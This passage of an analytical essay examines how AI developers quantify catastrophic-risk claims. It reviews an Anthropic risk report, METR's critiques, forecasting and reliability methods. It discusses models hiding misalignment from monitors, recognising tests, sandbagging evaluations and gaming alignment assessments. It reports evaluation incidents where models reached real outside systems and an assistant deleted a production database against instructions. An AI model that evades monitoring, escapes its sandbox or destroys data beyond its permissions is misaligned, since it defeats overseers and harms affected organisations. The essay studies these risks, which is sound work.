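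| Unknown pervasive misalignment: expected harm if it occurs | No separate claim | Ignorance |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment: share unprevented | Somewhat low (Claim 6) | Ignorance |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment: expected harm | Low, with less confidence than Claim 3 (Claim 4) | Ignorance about whether a trigger exists, chance in how often tasks contain it |
| Known or context-dependent misalignment: share unprevented | Low (Claim 5) | Chance in which attempts the monitors catch, ignorance about what they can recognise |
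| Harm through other pathways | Low (Claim 7) | Ignorance |
| Deliberately engineered misalignment | Low (Claim 8) | Ignorance about whether anyone has done it |

Most of the entries are ignorance, although the formula looks like a calculation about chance.

Claim 5 contains the best argument from chance. To cause harm that Anthropic could still reverse, a model would probably have to try many times, many of those attempts would be monitored, and staff need to notice only one. Suppose a monitor catches a tenth of all attempts. Over 30 attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. But if there is also a 20% chance that the monitor cannot recognise this kind of misbehaviour, that chance falls to 77%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 80%. Anthropic makes a separate argument for harm it could not reverse, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, where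 one success may be enough.

Mowshowitz objects to Claim 6. He thinks Anthropic would be unlikely to have prevented harm from pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, because the misalignment must have escaped every test. In the formula, the chance of occurrence and the share left unprevented both depend on whether oversight works, so both estimates can be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic claims only that prevention is "somewhat likely", which allows for this possibility.

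He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, because the trigger might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. That trigger would be almost absent from tests but common in real use, so its rarity in testing would not be reassuring.

Claim 7, that the eight pathways are a sufficient list, has a similar weakness. A company prepares for the dangers on its list, which Mowshowitz compares to a developer having already studied the test set. Success against those dangers is then weak evidence of how the company would handle one it had not thought of.

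### What "low" measures

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, rates the risk "very low but not negligible". Its *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026, on Mythos Preview, still rates the risk "very low", but higher than for previous models. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic held that its claims still supported "very low" for harm through the eight pathways, but chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased.

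This makes sense if we take Anthropic's definition of risk literally, because an expected harm has to include the chance that the argument is wrong. On that reading, the risk is "very low" if the argument is right, and the assessor's doubt about the argument raises it to "low", as in the x + y − xy result.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 100,000 if the argument is right and one in 100 if it is wrong. If doubt about the argument rises from 0.1% to 1%, the overall chance rises from 2 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000, even though the model and the argument have not changed.

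The appeal to caution suggests another reading, in which "very low" is the estimate and "low" includes a safety margin. Engineers also add margins, such as by making a beam thicker than their calculations require, but they state the margin so that others can check whether it is enough. A reader of Anthropic's rating cannot tell how large the margin is.

Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating, but points out that Anthropic did not need to appeal to uncertainty to reach it. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so it could not have been "very low".

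In the chapter on automated research, Anthropic treated doubt differently. It kept the rating at "low", even though it said, in a passage that Axios quotes, that it was "less confident in this assessment" than in prior risk reports. Its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in the models. A security commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. All three ratings are now "low", although one rose because of doubt, another rose because of a fault in a safeguard, and the third stayed the same despite greater doubt.

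The word also leaves room for disagreement about whether a model has reached a danger point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A single word can be enough for someone who must decide today whether to run a model and can't learn more first, as with the bet on a covered coin. Someone deciding what to do next needs more detail, because they must choose between spending money on better safeguards against a known rate of misbehaviour and spending it on finding out whether a serious flaw exists.

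### If the models can hide

Anthropic defines covert capabilities as the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on to evaluate and restrain its models. Its evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly in tests of reasoning without writing out the steps, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. Much of the remaining argument is that a danger is absent because nobody has seen it, which is sound only if somebody would have seen the danger had it been present. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

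In Claim 3, for example, Anthropic relies on four weaker sub-claims to conclude that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It judges such misalignment "unlikely" from experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" from experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned, "somewhat unlikely" from the current models' training, and "unlikely" from their alignment assessment.

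Independent evidence can add up in this way. If an assessor starts at even odds, two of the sub-claims might each, alone, lower her estimate to 10% ("unlikely", or odds of 1 to 9), and the other two to 25% ("somewhat unlikely", or 1 to 3). Multiplying all four odds gives 1 to 729, or a chance of 0.14%, which fits "very unlikely".

But all four sub-claims depend to some degree on misalignment being visible. If a misaligned model has a 5% chance of being able to hide from all four kinds of scrutiny, her estimate of the chance that the model is misaligned falls from 50% only to about 5%, which is about 36 times higher than if the evidence were independent. If she starts at 10%, her estimate falls to about 0.6%, compared with 0.015% for independent evidence. Further evidence that a hiding model could also produce would hardly lower the 5% or the 0.6%.

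Anthropic calls strong covert capabilities "unlikely" and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". The second judgement can be stronger than the first only if there are other reasons to think misalignment is improbable. Experience with earlier models is one such reason, but it counts only if those models could not hide misalignment either, which is easier to believe because they were less capable.

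Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, despite doubts about the evidence, which comes from evaluations. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them. He adds that a model's ability to recognise tests would undermine an alignment assessment far more if the model were dangerously misaligned. The 5% in the example should therefore be the chance that a misaligned model could hide, which may be well above the chance for models in general.

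Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Claude raised the concern, which Mowshowitz shares, that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment itself. The objection is useful, but if Claude had found nothing wrong, that would have been weak evidence, because a model that could hide its aims could also write a favourable review.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument, all of them forms of ignorance. Covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

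### What outside reviewers could check

METR had already examined an earlier version of this argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. The review gives each claim separate grades for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information, and METR's agreement. A reader can therefore see whether METR agreed with a claim and how well it thought Anthropic had supported it. METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating but found significant issues in the analysis behind it.

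METR was "Uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. This was the only one of four key claims that METR did not accept, and Claim 1 of the August report is its successor. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more, some of it perhaps worse. It also complained that Anthropic had never stated how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would contradict its conclusion. Without such a statement, nobody can tell which new findings should count as defeaters.

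Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. After learning privately how scale and training had changed, METR thought the models might differ too much for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

Anthropic privately told METR that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than its published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

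METR's agreement also depended on the weeks that Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident. By then, an early version of the model had been involved in an incident during a cybersecurity evaluation in January 2026, but nobody had noticed it. METR's statement was accurate because the incident did not happen in public use, but the case shows how long a serious event can go unrecorded.

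The incident came to light during a review that followed OpenAI's disclosure, on 21 July, that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. The review, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

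According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found these, including the January incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR. In all four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The same outside partner built all the evaluations.

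Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search, though its sensitivity is still uncertain. Finding all four known incidents is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with missing up to about half of all incidents. The share missed could be even higher, because the four incidents came from one partner's faulty set-up and so amount to little more than one independent check. The first scan might also have missed transcripts in which a model caused harm without leaving signs of internet access.

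Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. In its March verdict, METR had similarly accepted the level of risk but criticised the reasoning.

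However, the reviewers had less information this time than in March, when METR had unredacted material, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, so they could find weak inferences but could not check whether Anthropic had searched all the relevant transcripts. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

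## Risk models and forecasts of events that have never happened

When a company rates a catastrophic risk as "low", readers cannot tell how often the company expects harm or how sure it is. Nuclear engineers also had to estimate how often accidents that had never happened would occur, and they showed both the estimated frequency and their uncertainty about it on one graph.

### A curve for how often, a band for how sure

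Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick described the method in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They defined a risk by what could happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, a definition that Touzet and colleagues apply to AI. Kaplan and Garrick expressed likelihood as a "probability of frequency", meaning how strongly an analyst believes in each possible long-run rate. The long run can be a thought experiment, so the method also covers events that have never happened.

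The graph shows how often a loss of at least a given size occurs. An analyst who knew every relevant fact about a plant could draw a single curve, falling from frequent small losses to rare large ones. In practice she doesn't know them all, so she draws many curves, one for each set of facts she considers possible, and shades the band that contains most of her probability. Each curve describes the chance of losses if one set of facts is true, and the width of the band shows how uncertain she is about which set that is.

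Analysts can calculate the band by running one simulation loop inside another. The outer loop draws a value for each unknown fact, such as the failure rate of a type of valve or the right model of a region's faults. The inner loop holds those values fixed and simulates many years of chance events, which produces one curve. The program then repeats the process with new values. Where a formula can give the curve directly, it can replace the inner loop. Both methods keep chance and ignorance separate, as the seismic committee SSHAC required.

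### Both loops for one kind of attack

Suppose criminals will use an AI model to attempt a certain cyberattack 100 times a year. A successful attack has a 99% chance of costing $1 million and a 1% chance of costing $1 billion. The analyst doesn't know how often attempts succeed. She is 70% confident that the success rate is 0.1%, 25% confident that it is 1%, and 5% confident that it is 10%.

Her outer loop picks one of the three rates. Her inner loop then simulates, say, 10,000 years at that rate, drawing the result of each attempt and the cost of each success. After many passes through the outer loop, she has these results:

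| Success rate | Belief | Average yearly loss | Chance of a success in a year | Chance of a billion-dollar loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | $1.1 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 25% | $11 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | $110 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| Weighted average | | $9 million | 28% | 0.8% |

She can say that she is 95% sure the chance of a billion-dollar loss is at most 1% a year. Readers who see only the average, 0.8%, can't tell that about 60% of it comes from the success rate she finds least credible.

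If the program drew the unknown rate anew for every attempt, it would treat her ignorance of the rate as chance and put the probability of at least one success in a year at 56% instead of 28%. Simulating more years makes each curve smoother, but it doesn't show whether 70%, 25% and 5% were sensible beliefs.

### When nobody can defend the weights

If she has no good grounds for those three percentages, she can drop them and keep only the range. With interval probabilities, she would say that the chance of a billion-dollar loss is between 0.1% and 9.5% a year. A probability box gives such a range for every size of loss, using an upper and a lower curve. She claims only that the true curve lies between them.

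The ranges widen quickly as she admits more ignorance. If the number of attempts could also be anywhere from 20 to 500, the chance of a billion-dollar loss is between 0.02% and 39%. This range honestly reflects her uncertainty, but few officials could act on it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say such methods represent the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly but can require demanding calculations.

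Critics also object that readers easily misunderstand results that separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who hears "95% sure that the chance is at most 1%" may think that 95% of years will be free of large losses, or may remember only one of the two percentages. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* suggests comparing an interval with familiar events. For instance, a chance between 25% and 50% lies between the chance of two heads in two coin tosses and the chance of one head in one toss. The paper also reports some consensus among risk scientists that it is best to give a probability with a rating of the knowledge behind it (strong, moderate or weak). The analyst would then report "0.8%, based on weak knowledge", which is harder to misread but doesn't show an official how much higher the figure could go.

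### An AI risk model with only the outer loop

Murray and colleagues' method produced the nine curves in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They first choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They then estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on historical data where they can.

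To estimate what AI adds, they match each value with a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Experts then answer questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and states their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and may revise them.

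One risk model can take these experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. In another check, they replaced three of twelve probabilities with false ones and asked a human expert to review the scenario. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, although they had warned him that some values might be false. For one step, they had raised the estimate from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%.

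To combine the estimates, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's beliefs, and calculates the risk. It repeats this many times. Drawing every factor from the same expert keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, whereas drawing each from a different expert would partly cancel them out.

This procedure runs only the outer loop. Murray and colleagues write that "all randomness reflects epistemic uncertainty about parameters", and list the two-loop version as a possible extension. Their curves therefore leave out variation from year to year. In the illustration above, the same procedure would produce average losses of $1.1 million, $11 million and $110 million. A billion-dollar loss would not appear on the curve, even though its probability is 0.8% a year.

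Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate risk where rare events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately. In their summary, they say the method supports claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", but such claims would need the inner loop. Another of their examples, 90% confidence that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, does match what they calculated.

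The method also leaves out some shared causes. More criminals would presumably attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed, but the program samples the number of attackers and the chance of success without linking them. A larger problem is that every scenario relies on benchmark scores. If testers failed to elicit a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, all the estimates would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this, once included, would matter more than any other value in the risk model.

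### Task lengths that double every 3.6 months

A risk model for next year also needs a forecast of what AI will be able to do by then. Many forecasters use METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, the best public model will reach about 270 hours a year later.

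The 27 hours is itself an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR calculated such figures for an earlier set of 228 software tasks. METR ran each AI model on the tasks, usually more than once, and fitted a curve for the probability p of completing a task that takes a person time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its probability of success is one half. The estimate depends on luck in the runs and on the choice of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks and METR had few long ones. Adding long tasks would have narrowed the range more than repeating the same tasks.

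Errors in the measured horizons also make the slope of the trend uncertain. Suppose ten models appear at even intervals over 20 months, and each measured horizon is typically wrong by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. If the fitted doubling time is 3.6 months, its 95% range is 3.1 to 4.4 months, and the forecast for a year ahead runs from about 180 to 410 hours. Four times as many runs, on four times as many tasks, would halve the errors. The range for the doubling time would then be 3.3 to 3.9 months, and the range for the forecast 220 to 330 hours.

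But this narrower range assumes that the trend continues. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months tomorrow, the best model a year from now would reach only 89 hours, far below either range. Tests of past models, however many, cannot rule that out. Evidence about the causes of the trend, such as how fast developers can keep adding computing power, would be more useful.

Some errors affect the horizons much more than the trend. METR's estimate of how long a task takes people usually comes from about four attempts, and for 29% of the 228 tasks it is an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time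 is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would occur if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people.

The choice of tasks can change the slope too. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Tasks longer than any METR has tried could include another range of nearly equal difficulty.

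The tasks may also be a poor guide to real work, because METR mostly uses tasks that a computer can grade. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November study METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with figures for work inside two AI companies, and finds the horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred these horizons from a separate index of AI capability, and critics questioned whether it was the right measure. Still, the gap is far too large for noise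 in the runs to explain.

Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to judge such predictions early. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, after the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But the low end of the range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, barely above the previous record of about five. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original median, but they used new and harder tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

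### Forecasts of a catastrophe

Unlike a time-horizon forecast, a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe this century has no series of past measurements behind it, and many people regard it as little more than a statement of ignorance. Touzet and colleagues describe uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic, citing the lack of historical data, outside researchers' limited access, and training methods that leave even developers unable to explain how their models work.

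Others would give chance a larger part. A close election could decide whether a country regulates AI, and a mistake in one company's test set-up has already let a model reach real systems. To see what this view implies, imagine rerunning the century many times from today, with the same technology and the same people but different luck. Let r be the share of reruns that end in catastrophe. A forecaster's probability p is her average belief about r, and her total uncertainty, measured as a variance, splits into two parts:

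p × (1 − p) = average of r × (1 − r) + variance of r

Suppose her forecast is 5% because she is 10% confident that AI is dangerous enough to make r equal to 50%, and thinks r is zero otherwise. Then 53% of her uncertainty comes from chance and 47% from ignorance. If she instead thinks that dangerous AI would always cause a catastrophe, and is 5% confident that AI is dangerous, all of her uncertainty comes from ignorance. The forecast is the same, but in the first case better institutions or a luckier election could prevent the catastrophe even if AI is dangerous.

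Disagreement among experts is evidence of ignorance. Lohn cites a sceptical group that answered 0.1% and a concerned group that answered 25%. If both groups had known r, they would have given the same answer, however large a part luck played. But the size of the gap depends on whom the organisers invited, so it does not measure how much anyone could learn. There is also no obvious way to combine the two answers, since their arithmetic mean is about 13% and their geometric mean is about 1.6%.

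Agreement among forecasters can also mislead. In November 2026, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicted that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Such a large change in response to one estimate suggests that much of the uncertainty was ignorance. But because all the forecasters relied on that estimate, their agreement does not independently confirm it. Their forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they leave out much of the uncertainty that comes from political chance.

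### Which number to act on

Officials who receive a band of curves still have to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard costing $6 million a year would stop all the attacks in the earlier illustration. The average loss from those attacks is $9 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying.

The average is useful because it weights every possibility, including the worst, by its probability. No other number is better for someone who must decide now and cares only about the total loss. But the average can depend heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate precisely. If the analyst lowered the probability she assigns to the 10% success rate from 5% to 1%, and moved the other four percentage points to the lowest rate, the average would fall to $4.7 million and the safeguard would no longer be worth its price.

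A regulator may prefer a high percentile to an average because it requires developers to be confident that a risk is below a limit, as industrial standards do when they require 95% or 99% confidence in a failure rate. With an average, a developer could offset a serious possibility by being optimistic about everything else. But a percentile doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If a system has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it fail on every task, and otherwise never fails, the 95th percentile of its failure rate is zero. Many fears about AI concern unlikely but severe failures like this, so a regulator who uses a percentile should also ask for the average.

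The whole range is most useful to someone who can wait before deciding. Murray and colleagues suggest using it to find which unknown value most raises the upper end of the risk, and studying that first. In the illustration, suppose a study could reveal the true success rate before the official buys the safeguard. There is a 70% chance that the rate is 0.1%, in which case she would skip the safeguard and accept an average loss of $1.1 million. Otherwise she would buy it. Her expected cost for the year falls from $6 million to about $2.6 million, so the study is worth up to $3.4 million, a figure she could not have worked out from the average or the 95th percentile.

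## Restating a claim about rare misbehaviour as a reliability engineer would

An official can compare a $6 million safeguard with a $9 million average loss only if someone has estimated how often attacks succeed and what they cost. She can't make that comparison from a developer's claim that "our coding agent very rarely takes destructive actions without permission", because it includes no numbers for frequency or cost. A reliability engineer would ask what counts as a destructive action, which tasks and how much use the claim covers, and what would make the developer withdraw it. The following example answers these questions with invented numbers for an agent that handles 50,000 tasks a day.

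### Defining the failure

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks anyone who makes such a claim to state the property they promise, how far people will depend on it, and what they assume about the system's surroundings. The property should be an effect in the world, not a signal inside the software. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw because its software blocked reverse thrust until both landing gears were compressed, and the aircraft first slid on water for nine seconds. The software met its specification, but the designers needed it to block reverse thrust only in the air.

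A developer would make a similar mistake by counting the delete commands that her agent issues without asking, because many deletions are harmless and the agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it. She would do better to count the tasks in which the agent destroys production data or stops a production service without the user's permission, where "production" means the systems a business runs on. This definition covers an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

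Less serious failures need their own targets. The National Research Council gives the example of a railway signal, which might wrongly show "stop" once in 10,000 hours but wrongly show "go" only once in 100 million hours.

She also has to decide how to record the commands that a monitor blocks. The absence of harm after a block does not show that the command was dangerous, so someone has to work out what it would have done, perhaps by running it on a copy of the system. The log should also separate false alarms from missed dangers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that a log without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to interpret it cautiously.

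### From "very rarely" to a number

The developer defines the operational profile by drawing tasks at random from last month's customer requests and running them in copies of customers' systems. She sets the exposure at the next million tasks, or about 20 days of use, and the target at no more than one failure per million tasks. At exactly that rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure over the exposure, so anyone who took "very rarely" to mean that no failure would happen this month would want a stricter target.

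By the 3/n rule, the engineer needs about 3 million tasks with no detected failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. If her monitoring catches only 90% of failures, she needs about 3.3 million.

Suppose she runs them all and sees no failure. She still has to list her assumptions, her doubt about each, and how often the agent might fail if that assumption is false. The last column multiplies the doubt by the failure rate:

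| Assumption | Doubt | Failure rate if it is false | Expected failures added per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test tasks represent real use | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| The agent does not behave better because it recognises tests | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Tasks are independent | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Monitoring catches 90% of failures | 5% | 1 in 500,000 | 0.1 |

If at most one of the assumptions is false, there is an 82% chance that all four hold. The case where all four hold adds 0.8 failures per million at the target rate, bringing the total to about 23 per million. The first doubt alone contributes 20 times the target.

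Running ten times as many test tasks would lower the total only from 23 to about 22, whereas halving the first doubt would lower it to 13. The developer should therefore work on that doubt before running more tests. She could compare the mix of test tasks with this month's requests, or look for customers whose systems differ from her copies of them.

To reduce the first row from 20 to 0.2, she would have to cut the doubt from 2% to 0.02%, which few people could justify. She could instead leave it at 2% and show that the agent would fail at most once in 100,000 tasks even if the test was unrepresentative. If she can name the conditions that worry her, 300,000 clean tasks under those conditions would support that limit.

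Strigini (2025) calls this a backup claim. He thinks safety analyses often contain material that could support one, but that it goes unused because it would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

The average of 23 also combines two very different outcomes. There would most probably be about one failure in the next million tasks, but there is a 2% chance of about 1,000. The developer should report both, because a customer can prepare for one lost database but perhaps not for a thousand.

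### What would void the claim

The National Research Council treats a modified system as a new one and wants its developers to re-examine the evidence after every change. It also describes a safety system whose designers assumed it would have to act at most ten times a year. If it acts far more often, operators should take it out of service, or protect it in some other way, until they have checked the safety argument under the new conditions. Discovering a new kind of security weakness can also reopen the case, even if the software has not changed.

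With conditions of this kind added, the developer's claim might read:

> Version 5 of the agent, with its current tools and permissions, destroys production data or stops a production service without permission on at most one in a million tasks like those our customers sent last month. We are 95% confident of this because we observed no failures in 3.3 million test tasks, assuming that our monitoring catches 90% of failures. Allowing for doubt about our assumptions, we expect about 23 failures in the next million tasks, mainly because there is a 2% chance that the true rate is one in 1,000. The claim lapses if one failure is confirmed, if the model or its instructions, tools or permissions change, or if more than 1% of requests are of a kind missing from the test.

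This is less comforting than "very rarely", but a customer can check it and decide whether to grant the agent access.

### Finding and fixing faults

If a failure does occur, the developer will try to remove its cause and test again. Engineers call the resulting improvement reliability growth. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system, whose engineers repaired faults as they found them. The figures have no stated unit of time, but the ratio in the last column does not depend on it:

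| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Testing time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Even if the ratio of testing time to mean time to failure got no worse than in the last row, reaching a mean of a million hours would take 70 million hours of testing, or about 8,000 years on one machine.

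Testing has diminishing returns because some faults cause failures much more often than others. Testers usually find a fault that causes a failure once in 100 hours long before one that does so once in 10,000 hours, so they remove the faults that cause the most failures first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

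These figures also depend on successful repairs. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long run without a failure. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, a further repair was as likely to make the software worse as better.

The same worry is greater when a developer retrains a language model, because the weights that produce one unwanted behaviour also produce much of the model's useful behaviour. If the developer instead removes the agent's permission to delete production data, they can test that fix separately from the model.

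### What an old version's record is worth

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how far a good record can carry over to an improved version. Suppose an assessor knows the old version's failure rate, y, and thinks there is a probability x that the new version is worse. If she knows nothing else about the new version and has not yet tested it, its worst-case chance of failure on the next task is again x + y − xy. With an old rate of one in a million and 1% doubt, this is about 1%, roughly 10,000 times the old rate.

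An assessor could instead apply her beliefs about the old version to the new one and update them with new tests. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is too optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the old version fails once in a million tasks and a 10% chance that it fails once in ten. If she holds the same beliefs about the new version, 100 tasks without a failure almost rule out the higher rate and lower her expected failure rate to about 1.3 in a million.

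But suppose the update would have improved the bad case to one failure in 100. The new version is then at least as good as the old one in both cases, but a bad version is harder to detect because it now has a 37% chance of passing the test. Her expected failure rate after 100 clean tasks should therefore be about 390 in a million.

Some developers may not know when their evidence no longer applies. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. A developer who builds a coding agent on such a model needs either a guarantee that the model won't change or a claim that rests on parts she controls.

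### Letting clean use support wider use

A developer who cannot run millions of tests on each new version can release it in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how large each stage can be, using self-driving vehicles as an example. It defines a confidence horizon as the amount of future use over which the chance of an accident stays below a chosen limit.

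The horizon is a multiple of the clean record so far, and the multiple depends on how confident the assessor was at the start that the system had no dangerous faults. If the assessor wants 95% confidence that the next stage will be clean, a 92% prior belief allows a stage five times as long as the record, an 82% belief allows one as long as the record, and a 50% belief allows one only a fifth as long. These figures come from the worst-case reasoning behind conservative Bayesian inference.

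Suppose the coding agent has completed 1,000 clean tasks and the developer wants to reach a million. She needs four stages with a 92% belief and 38 with a 50% belief. Staging limits the risk she accepts at each decision, but it cannot make a doubtful system safe. With the 50% belief, each stage brings a new chance of failure, so the total risk is much larger than 5% and could reach almost 50%.

The horizon also runs out faster as use grows. If a pilot runs 1,000 tasks a day for 100 days without a failure, the 92% belief gives a horizon of 500,000 tasks. That would last 500 days at the pilot's pace, but only ten days once the agent handles 50,000 tasks a day. For a fleet that grows steadily from nothing, Bishop and colleagues find that a horizon of five times the past operation lasts only about 1.45 times the elapsed calendar time. After a year, the operator can therefore look ahead about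 a year and a half rather than five years. A sudden rise in production shortens this further, so they suggest increasing production gradually.

The method works better for a heavy truck in a mine than for a car on public roads, because few people could justify strong confidence that a consumer car's driving software has no dangerous faults. A general-purpose coding agent is more like the car. Early in a release, the developer can instead rely on a belief that the failure rate is too low to matter over the next stage. This gives nearly the same result, but the approximation fails as use grows.

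The National Research Council is more sceptical of controlled release, which it says rarely gives high confidence even in less critical software. The two positions are compatible because Bishop and colleagues promise confidence only about the next stage. A developer still needs strong evidence from other sources to predict the agent's behaviour over its whole lifetime.

### Failures need a denominator

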